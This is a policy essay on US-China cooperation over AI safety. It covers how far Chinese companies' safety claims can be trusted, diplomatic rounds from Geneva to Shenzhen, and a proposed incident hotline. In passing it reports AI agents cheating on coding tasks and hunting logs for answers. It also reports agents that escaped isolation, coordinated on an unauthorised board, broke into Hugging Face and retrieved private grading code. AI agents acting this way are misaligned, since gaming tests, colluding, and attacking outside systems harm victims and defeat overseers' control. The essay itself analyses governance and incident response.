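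Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects a major incident to make Beijing even more secretive. Citing its handling of COVID-19, she argued on the Trivium China Podcast that the government would withhold information about what had happened. She thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

COVID-19 is only one precedent, and a cyberattack would leave different evidence. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a foreign company, the victim would have its own records and could disclose the attack, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI published its account. If an accident happened inside DeepSeek's data centre, no outside company would have such records. Schaefer's prediction is therefore most plausible for accidents that stay inside China, including near misses that foreign researchers could learn from before anyone got hurt.

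American disclosure can also be slow. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Australia's healthcare system in June 2026, and that the company discovered the breach only in August and told the Australian government in September. No comprehensive federal law guarantees that the American public will hear about such incidents. But the Australian prime minister could disclose the breach and complain about it, and journalists could ask OpenAI what else its agents had done.

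### The national-security case

Besides objecting to secrecy, Remler argues in his June 2026 CNAS report that the party treats AI as a tool of statecraft, and that China's AI rules exist to keep the technology under political control, not to make it safe in the Western sense. He calls those who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of power. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, sees Beijing's proposals for global AI governance as part of an effort to strengthen the party at home and spread authoritarianism abroad.

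Company statements about risk can serve purposes other than safety. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American companies discuss. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but he still used a remark about risk to argue for going faster.

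Chinese commentators make the same accusation against American companies. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development a "self-serving bid for profit". In the West, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. These criticisms are fair, but they don't make DeepSeek's statements any more believable. If a motive to mislead is a reason to discount what a company says, Anthropic's statements should be discounted as well.

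A better reply to Remler is that Beijing, though it can compel a company, has no reason to distort everything the company's researchers find. It would gain nothing obvious from a false finding that Qwen's agents cheat, but it could gain a lot from understating how well a model attacks American networks or from hiding an attack that had already happened. Western researchers should therefore be more suspicious of findings on some subjects than on others. Remler's position allows for this, because he does not dispute that cooperation on "narrow technical questions" may have merits.

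His most damaging evidence about Chinese models also comes from tests that required no trust in the developers. He cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. Some of the scores in his charts of hacking ability come from Concordia AI in Beijing, which ran a public benchmark on a standard testing framework. He seems willing to use Chinese evidence in a national-security report when the method is open.

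Several of his remedies involve more testing. He wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, it had published only three assessments of Chinese models. He also wants the Energy Department to set up a classified programme that attacks the models to find their weaknesses.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test many Chinese models themselves because the companies publish the weights, so the premise that outsiders cannot check anything is the weakest of the three. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI evaluated it for the US government. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 also appeared potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks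 and to hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions take over an agent. The US government has no obvious reason to flatter Z.ai, so this favourable finding deserves some trust.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI separately tested the model on narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Both governments could examine the model themselves, so they did not have to rely on Z.ai's account of how dangerous it was.

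Outsiders can also look for the cheating that DeepSeek described. For *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and other coding models the same tools and instructions, and tasks hard enough to tempt them to cheat. They ran each agent three times on every task without network access and analysed the records of its actions. A released model may behave better than it did halfway through training, so finding no cheating would not refute DeepSeek's engineers. If the model cheated in this test too, that would be good evidence that the problem did not come from a quirk of DeepSeek's servers.

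Outsiders cannot learn from a model's weights what happened in training, which tests the company ran but did not disclose, or whether anyone on the safety team could have stopped the release. They may also lose access to the weights, since the options Beijing has discussed with developers include a ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Testers can do some work without the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the weights came out, according to the release date in Callahan (2026), *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*. But UK AISI planned to wait for the weights before giving K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2.

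When nobody can check a company's safety claims, the next best evidence is that it has given up sales or performance for safety. Careless companies will copy what a careful company says, but they are less likely to make the same sacrifices.

### Grades of evidence

A Western researcher could sort the evidence Chinese companies offer of their safety work into six grades, from weakest to strongest. The order is rough, since a very specific admission can be stronger evidence than a minor sacrifice.

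1. A signed pledge. DeepSeek promised in December 2024 to assess its models before release. A careless company could have signed just as easily, so the signature shows that DeepSeek knew what others expected of it and not much else.

2. A statement by a named person. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in November 2026 that models' biological abilities would soon be able to do harm. He put his reputation behind a prediction that later tests could prove wrong. That is decent evidence of what Yao thinks and weak evidence of what Tencent will do.

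3. A detailed admission of failure. DeepSeek's engineers had little reason to invent an agent that broke their file system, so a counterpart can believe that it happened. The counterpart should not conclude that it happened only once, or that nothing worse did.

4. A measurement by the company's own method. The Qwen team reported that cheating fell to 0.56%. Until someone else tries the method, the safest reading is that the cheating Qwen's monitor can detect became rare. An American lab could run a similar monitor on its own agents and compare the results.

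5. A costly act. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and accepted a weaker model. Few companies would do that for show, but a careless company afraid of the government's proposed export ban might have done the same. The act is good evidence that Moonshot will give up performance under pressure, and weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted.

6. A result that outsiders can reproduce. Suppose a Z.ai engineer says that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's tests point the same way, and a sceptic with enough computing power can download the models and run a new set of attacks. If GLM-5.2 did worse than its rivals, the sceptic should believe the new results over both Z.ai and CAISI. If it did better, the engineer's employer and government would no longer be a reason to doubt the claim.

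## The forms of dialogue and what each has produced

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, but outsiders can learn what went wrong during its training, or hear about an accident before it spreads, only if someone in China is willing and allowed to tell them. Governments, private experts and companies have all tried to make such contacts. Governments have the most authority but have met least often.

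### Geneva and the nuclear statement

On May 14, 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks about AI. The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, and the next round came more than two years later.

The delegations had come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the US and wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, including misuse by China. The Chinese side was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with Washington. It seems to have treated AI much as earlier diplomats treated climate change, as an area where the two countries could cooperate despite their other disputes. The agencies that regulate AI in China had supporting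 roles. The Chinese delegates also objected to American export controls on AI chips, which US officials were unlikely to lift in exchange for talks on safety.

They also disagreed about where global rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in setting them. The US did not endorse that, and it avoided even the words "rules" and "standards".

The Geneva meeting produced little, like most first meetings between rivals, though both governments described the day as constructive. The lack of any follow-up was the bigger failure. The two governments agreed to hold a second round, but then Trump returned to office, the US government lost interest, and officials went back to arguing about chips.

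In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China, Concordia AI treats this as a result of the Geneva talks. That may be right, but the two leaders could have reached this agreement without those talks.

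The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so it leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, targeting and communications, where a false alarm could lead a person to make the wrong decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and on detailed ways of assessing the risk, and then to bring in Britain, France and Russia. The promise also changed very little for Washington, because American policy already required a human in the loop.

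### From Beijing to New York

After Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start an AI dialogue. Trump was vaguer, saying in a Fox News interview transcribed by Geopolitechs that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them in place while the two countries were competing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more specific aim, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off. Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

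On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with the US, in New York. The talks that day covered AI, tariffs and investment. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the US proposed a way for each country to notify the other of national security incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion.

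That is a change from Geneva, where the chip controls were one of China's main complaints. China may have found it easier to leave them out because the same people were negotiating trade on the same day and could raise chips then.

China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The New York talks were the eighth round under that mechanism, so AI is now part of an established series of meetings. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks too.

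Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the agreement consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House fact sheet, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcements continued to use the term AI.

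The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit did not resolve their old disagreement about the UN. On September 28, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the US about AI, while insisting on the UN's central role, Xinhua reported.

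### Shenzhen, and a round that may not have happened

Bessent described the American agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

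Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, they pledged greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump told Fox News afterwards that they would work together on sensible rules, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN.

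Trump's other remarks that week make it hard to know what rules he had in mind. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but said the technology had some bad elements that needed watching. The following week, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* covers both Trump's remarks and Bessent's claim.

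If both governments mean it, this understanding goes much further than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But it isn't in any written statement from the summit, and the public account of it comes from one American official in a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in two minutes is "involved" in the decision, but it is unclear whether Trump and Xi would accept that as human control.

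Both governments had promised the next round of the dialogue in November. UDN reported that they had confirmed the date as November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism, with meetings in person and online. By December 5, neither government appeared to have published an account of the round, and there was no sign in Chinese or English news coverage that it had taken place.

The officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the round, since November 27 was the day after Thanksgiving and an odd day for an American delegation to work. The governments may also have counted the Shenzhen summit as the November round, because Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue. Postponement seems the most likely, but only because governments usually announce successful talks. The round has no known result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami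 on December 14 and 15, according to Fakti's *Trump*.

### Who speaks for China, and who for the US

After the May summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mapped the Chinese agencies that deal with AI. His *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* matches each agency to the subjects it could usefully discuss. The table condenses part of that work.

| Body | Its part in AI policy | Best suited to discussing |
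|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules | Mandatory testing and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries | AI policy as a whole |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects | Where the technology is heading |
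| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses and supports the CAC's technical work | Applications and industry standards |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Runs global AI diplomacy through its arms control department | International governance |

The CAC is the obvious partner for talks about frontier models. Its standards committee, TC260, has a new working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become important. The CAC is also close to the top leadership, because it serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But its main job is controlling what people in China read and write, and it has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials.

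Sheehan sees this problem throughout the system. The Chinese officials who are good at talking to Americans often have little power, while many powerful officials have neither the experience nor the wish to do so. He thought the NDRC would be a sensible choice to lead the delegation, partly because of its ties to He Lifeng, its former head. He also warned that China will pick its own delegates and have views about the American ones.

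The people who came to Shenzhen fit his map fairly well. According to UDN, Xi brought Cai Qi and He Lifeng, along with the foreign minister, the finance minister and the head of the NDRC. So senior officials who oversee most of the important agencies have heard at least some of the discussion. But UDN's list includes no one from the CAC itself and no one whose job is testing models.

The American list has the same gap. Trump brought the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, the trade representative, the ambassador and two White House aides. Bessent can speak for the president and knows He Lifeng from years of trade talks, but the Treasury doesn't test AI models. The government's testers work at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. If the next round is about testing before release, someone from CAISI and someone from TC260 should probably attend, even if Bessent and He make the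 announcements.

CAISI's natural counterpart would be a Chinese AI safety institute. China instead has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and its origins explain why it is hard to use as a counterpart. In 2024, as the Biden administration prepared the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign experts told Chinese officials that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese specialists who cared about safety pushed for one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it.

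The government settled on CnAISDA, an association of existing organisations that debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the NDRC, although it is formally outside the government. Its members include capable testers such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but Sheehan is unsure whether the association has any power that its members lack on their own. Its best-known product is the 2025 reissue of the Chinese companies' safety commitments. A foreign institute could reasonably send CnAISDA an invitation, but to compare test results, it would make more sense to write to the laboratory that ran the tests.

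### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks continued between the two rounds of official talks. Concordia AI has counted 12 Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, but it is unclear how many included company staff. The best-known dialogues are mainly meetings of scientists, academics and former officials.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Meetings have taken place in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. People from Chinese companies, including Zhipu, took part in that meeting.

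These red lines were not binding on anyone, including Zhipu. They look very similar to the dangers that TC260 listed two and a half years later in Framework 3.0. The scientists may have influenced the drafters, since the circle of Chinese experts on the subject is small. But the drafters also had a summer of real break-outs to draw on, and would probably have covered deception and escapes without Bengio's influence.

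The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a narrower dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. Its participants are mostly scholars, retired officers and former diplomats. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has led the Chinese side, and in 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general, jointly argued for shared rules on military AI. The two institutions have also worked on a common glossary, which is useful for words like *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

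Ideas from these talks may reach governments. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries set up communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and in September they agreed to do so. But Bessent has said that the notification mechanism was an American proposal. The idea was probably circulating on both sides by then, and nobody outside the negotiations can say whose version the negotiators read.

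Western companies have also had their most direct contact with Chinese experts in unofficial talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the Chinese side could speak about Chinese policy and research but not about what happens inside a Chinese company before a release.

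For a governance researcher, the main weakness of the unofficial dialogues is that academics can't explain the companies' decisions. If OpenAI's staff want to know how DeepSeek decided that a model was safe to publish, a professor at Tsinghua can only pass the question on.

### Company to company

Direct contact between the companies is even more limited. It happens mostly at conferences, such as the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the big machine learning meetings, where engineers from rival laboratories present papers and talk informally. These conversations can't commit anyone to anything, and a nervous employee can stick to what is in the paper.

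Zhipu and the leading American developers have signed at least one common text, the Seoul commitments. It is more a set of parallel promises than an agreement between laboratories, and it doesn't require the signatories to tell each other anything.

Company executives sometimes travel with politicians. The Straits Times notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia was at both the Beijing and Washington summits. But Nvidia sells chips to model developers, and Huang had a large commercial interest in the export controls.

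American officials have reportedly floated a more ambitious idea, in which laboratories in both countries would police themselves and share information with each other. This would let the engineers who understand an incident warn other engineers directly, without going through a treasury and a vice premier's office.

It would also require a lot from people who have little to do with each other. A Chinese developer would have to name someone with the authority to share test results, and it is hard to say who that would be outside ByteDance. American companies would have to ask their lawyers about competition law. The companies also already "police themselves", with the results that METR and the Future of Life Institute have found.

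Trust is also a problem. American officials and developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and Beijing calls the accusations groundless. An Anthropic safety researcher who wanted to send Moonshot details of a model's failures would first have to persuade colleagues who believe Moonshot copies their work. The idea might work for something small, such as exchanging emergency contact details. Right now, a DeepSeek security engineer who found signs of an attack by an American company's agents would most likely have to write to that company's public address.

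### The incident channel, tried on a real case

The September agreement created a channel in principle. Nobody has published how it would work, so imagining that it had existed two months earlier is the best way to see what it needs.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

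China had good reason to care about the break-in because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish their model weights on Hugging Face. An intruder with enough access could in theory tamper with a model that thousands of companies then download. There is no evidence that OpenAI's agents did so, but a Chinese official who learned of the break-in on the first day could not have ruled it out.

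OpenAI, the developer, had the agents' logs, and Hugging Face, the victim, had the records of the intrusion, so one of them would have noticed it before either government. The channel would therefore have depended on one of the two companies telling Washington quickly.

A hotline can't help until the developer knows about an incident, which can take weeks. OpenAI did not discover its June intrusion in Australia until August.

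**Who would decide to warn?** If OpenAI had called the government on the first evening, an official would have had to judge whether an attack by one American company's agents on another American company concerned China. Bessent leads the dialogue, so perhaps the Treasury would have decided, after consulting CAISI and the intelligence agencies. Some of them would surely have argued against warning Beijing, because doing so would reveal that OpenAI had lost control of its agents and perhaps which security flaws the agents had used.

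If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, the company would have had to report a serious incident to the authorities, which is an advantage over the American arrangement. But the report would presumably have gone to the CAC or its cybersecurity bodies, while He Lifeng and the trade officials handle the dialogue with the US. Somebody would have had to pass it to the trade officials and get permission to send it abroad. In a commentary on the website Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) observes that Bessent is in charge of the hotline on the American side and that no Chinese agency has clearly taken it on.

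**What would the message need to say?** It could be quite short. An American official might have sent something like this:

> AI agents that an American company was testing have escaped and broken into Hugging Face. No person or government told them to attack. The company is shutting them down. We do not yet know whether they changed any Chinese developers' files. We have attached a list of signs to look for. Please tell us within 12 hours if you find any of them, and call this number with questions.

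The second sentence matters most and is the hardest to prove. Xiao Qian has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and 700 agents breaking into a company together would look much like a planned operation. At first, a Chinese reader would have to trust Washington's claim without proof. The logs could support it later, particularly if an outside group had examined them, as METR did in August.

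Chinese developers would want to know which of their accounts to check. The US could tell them that in the message without explaining how the agents got in, so it wouldn't reveal a method of attack.

The channel still lacks most of the rules that this exchange would have needed.

- Nobody has defined an incident. In September, Bessent spoke of national security incidents, and by November he was speaking of any serious incident involving a country's own models. The break-in at Hugging Face easily meets the second description and might not meet the first.
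- It is unclear who decides whether an incident qualifies. Wang sees this as the main point of disagreement, with China unwilling to let the US set the threshold alone. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has made a similar point about risk assessments in general, which she says China would not accept on terms that Washington had defined by itself.
- The governments have not said who will staff the channel. A warning at three in the morning is of little use if it goes to a trade official's inbox.
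- There is no deadline. Twelve hours and three months are both "prompt" if nobody has agreed on a number.
- Neither side has promised to do anything when a warning arrives. The receiving government could ignore it, as China did when the Pentagon called during the balloon dispute of 2023, or publish it to embarrass the sender.

The last problem could stop governments from using the channel at all. Chinese officials already describe American models as a threat to China's infrastructure, and a confidential warning about OpenAI would have helped them make that case. A Chinese admission would be just as useful to Washington. An agreement to keep warnings private for, say, 30 days would make the first call easier. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who also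 wants a common understanding of how each side should respond, so that a technical failure doesn't turn into a military crisis.

A second case from 2026 shows how awkward the definition could get. According to CNN reporting that Wang retells, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation.

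Wang suspects that this near miss prompted the September agreement, because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has connected the two, and the dates are weak evidence. The case is still a good test for whoever writes the rules, because a chatbot's mistake could have led American troops to board a Chinese ship even though no AI system escaped, no company was involved and nothing was hacked. Under Bessent's later description it might well count as a serious incident involving an American model, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to report it.

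## What the two sides could learn from each other

Governments would use the incident channel after an accident, but researchers could share useful information well before one, such as a method for testing a model or an account of a safeguard that failed. Mutual learning here means exchange that lowers risk for both sides without giving either an advantage it could use against the other.

Boeing and Airbus do this when they share safety information while competing for the same customers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) draw the comparison in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It only goes so far. A safer airliner is no better as a weapon, while some of the work that makes AI models safer also makes them more capable. So anyone deciding what to share should ask three questions about it:

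1. Does the information raise capability? The receiver might use it to build a stronger or more dangerous model.
2. Does it expose a weakness? It might show an enemy how to attack the sender, or how far behind the sender is.
3. Can the receiver check it? If not, it is worth only as much as the sender's word.

The first two adapt a warning in *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The brief warns that private talks could spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive power, or reveal how advanced a country or company already is. The third comes from diplomatic experience. During Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, the two governments agreed not to knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable,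 because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

Suppose a DeepSeek engineer tells Anthropic that agents search old log files for leftover answers. This is a good finding to share because it teaches Anthropic almost nothing about building a stronger model, DeepSeek has already restricted access to the files, and Anthropic can check its own logs the same afternoon. A recipe for making a model better at finding flaws in web browsers is a poor candidate because it would help the recipient build a stronger model, even if the sender only wants to help defenders. Most items fall between these two, and it often makes sense to share them in less detail.

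### What diplomats and scientists would put on the agenda

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled 13 people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance of meaningful progress, given all the ways talks between the two countries fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

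Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could happen. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

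- the risk that current or near-future models help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments mostly want the same thing. Open-source software is not on this list, although the former officials had thought it feasible.

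Kimmel polled only thirteen people, found through personal connections and referrals. Seven were former officials, so one of them changing their mind could move a topic across the 50% line. All seven had worked for the American government, so their scores do not show what a Chinese negotiator would consider feasible. The disagreement between the groups is still informative because it is more about politics than danger. People who have spent years watching talks with China collapse expect the next ones to collapse too. They may be right, or they may be giving too much weight to their bad experiences.

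In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the US, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, then rated the two countries' overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

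The overlap was strong on four subjects. Both countries' documents call for reliable systems and for giving users information about how they work, and both support using AI to improve safety and consulting outside experts and companies. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, liability, risk assessment and information disclosure. Western researchers probably most want to hear from Chinese companies about the last two.

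The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities doesn't show that the two sides' tests measured different things. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals in 2024, but as a type of forbidden content, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that refused to give a formula but helped with the other steps could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

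Both sides of this comparison are now dated. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its benchmark. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that the US government has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Kimmel's poll supports that caution, because the subjects with the strongest overlap, such as reliability, mostly concern product quality, while the ones Kimmel's panel rated highest are about weapons.

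The topic of using AI to find and fix security flaws does well in both studies. But the studies are not independent, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from Siddiqui's paper.

The Singapore Consensus is the only one of the three that company staff from both countries contributed to. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of the listed contributors are from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Tencent.

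Bengio and colleagues call research that developers can share with little risk to themselves "areas of mutual interest." Their examples include risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, some methods of verification, and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. They agree with Kimmel's panel about biological weapons and want studies of how much a model helps an attacker. They go further than the panel on loss of control, which is not among its four leading topics. Their priorities there include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and written reasoning that stays faithful enough for people to monitor.

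Contributors to this list agreed only that the subjects on it deserve research. The list is still useful to a researcher at Anthropic who wants to raise loss of control with someone at Alibaba, because colleagues of both have already put their names to a list that includes it.

### What Chinese companies could take from the West

Chinese companies can already read most of what Western ones have written about testing for dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a public document of 217 pages, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with sections on threat models, tests by outsiders and whether the model deliberately underperformed. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, for biological information and for evading human oversight. An engineer at Alibaba could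 use the report's table of contents as a decent plan for a first safety report.

Published reports are much less useful for learning how a company makes decisions. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that he often could not tell what Google's scores meant, and that Google had kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. A Chinese governance researcher would learn more by asking someone at Google who discussed the last result that came close to a threshold and what they did about it. IAPS lists practical lessons like this among the topics it considers fairly safe.

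Chinese law gives companies little reason to write frontier safety frameworks, but these would fit into the emergency response system that China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside both. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency response into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI developers and officials should do in each.

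| Phase | What it would mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | The company names dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards each would trigger, and shares threats with other developers |
| Monitoring and early warning | The company tests its models at set intervals and watches for suspicious requests; computing providers look for signs of AI copying itself |
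| Response and rescue | The company restricts or suspends the model, fixes the problem and reports it |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators work out what failed without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents |

A frontier safety framework mostly serves the first two phases. Regulators could require one by extending an existing standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard already requires a provider to keep documents on its training data, its annotation rules and its plan for monitoring the service, and then to show that its model passes tests for 31 risks. Zhang and colleagues would add the framework to the documents and catastrophic risks to the tests, perhaps using the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The framework would have to name several capabilities that the company's current model lacks and state what the company will do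 when a model acquires one.

The proposal suits China partly because it does not require anyone to believe that disaster is close. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's argument that promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" let people prepare for a catastrophe without agreeing on when it might come. CAICT ranked loss of control low because it seemed distant. An official who shares that view could accept the proposal, since a company would pay for most of the safeguards only if a model gained the capability.

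The standard has two serious gaps, though, both created by open weights. It covers services to the public, so it may not apply to a company that only publishes weights. Its third phase also requires the developer to suspend a dangerous model, which Moonshot or Z.ai cannot do once people have downloaded it. An open-weight developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on the first two phases, and a threshold is useful only if the company tests for it before uploading the weights.

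Zhang and colleagues also note that frameworks deal best with dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure, and that a company that audits itself has reasons to underreport. In its February 2024 draft of the standard, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later draft left out the mention of biological and chemical weapons. A Western researcher who meets someone from the committee could usefully ask why.

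### What Western companies could take from China

Chinese companies have years of experience with compulsory testing before release, and Western companies have very little. The 31 risks they test for cover political and other content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. No American company would want the list, since much of the work that goes into passing the tests is censorship, but the experience of being tested is more useful. California's law on safety frameworks lets each developer choose its own thresholds. If American legislators ever set numerical pass marks, compliance staff at Alibaba could explain how long the tests take, whether companies start training their models to pass them, and what a regulator does with a model that nearly passes.

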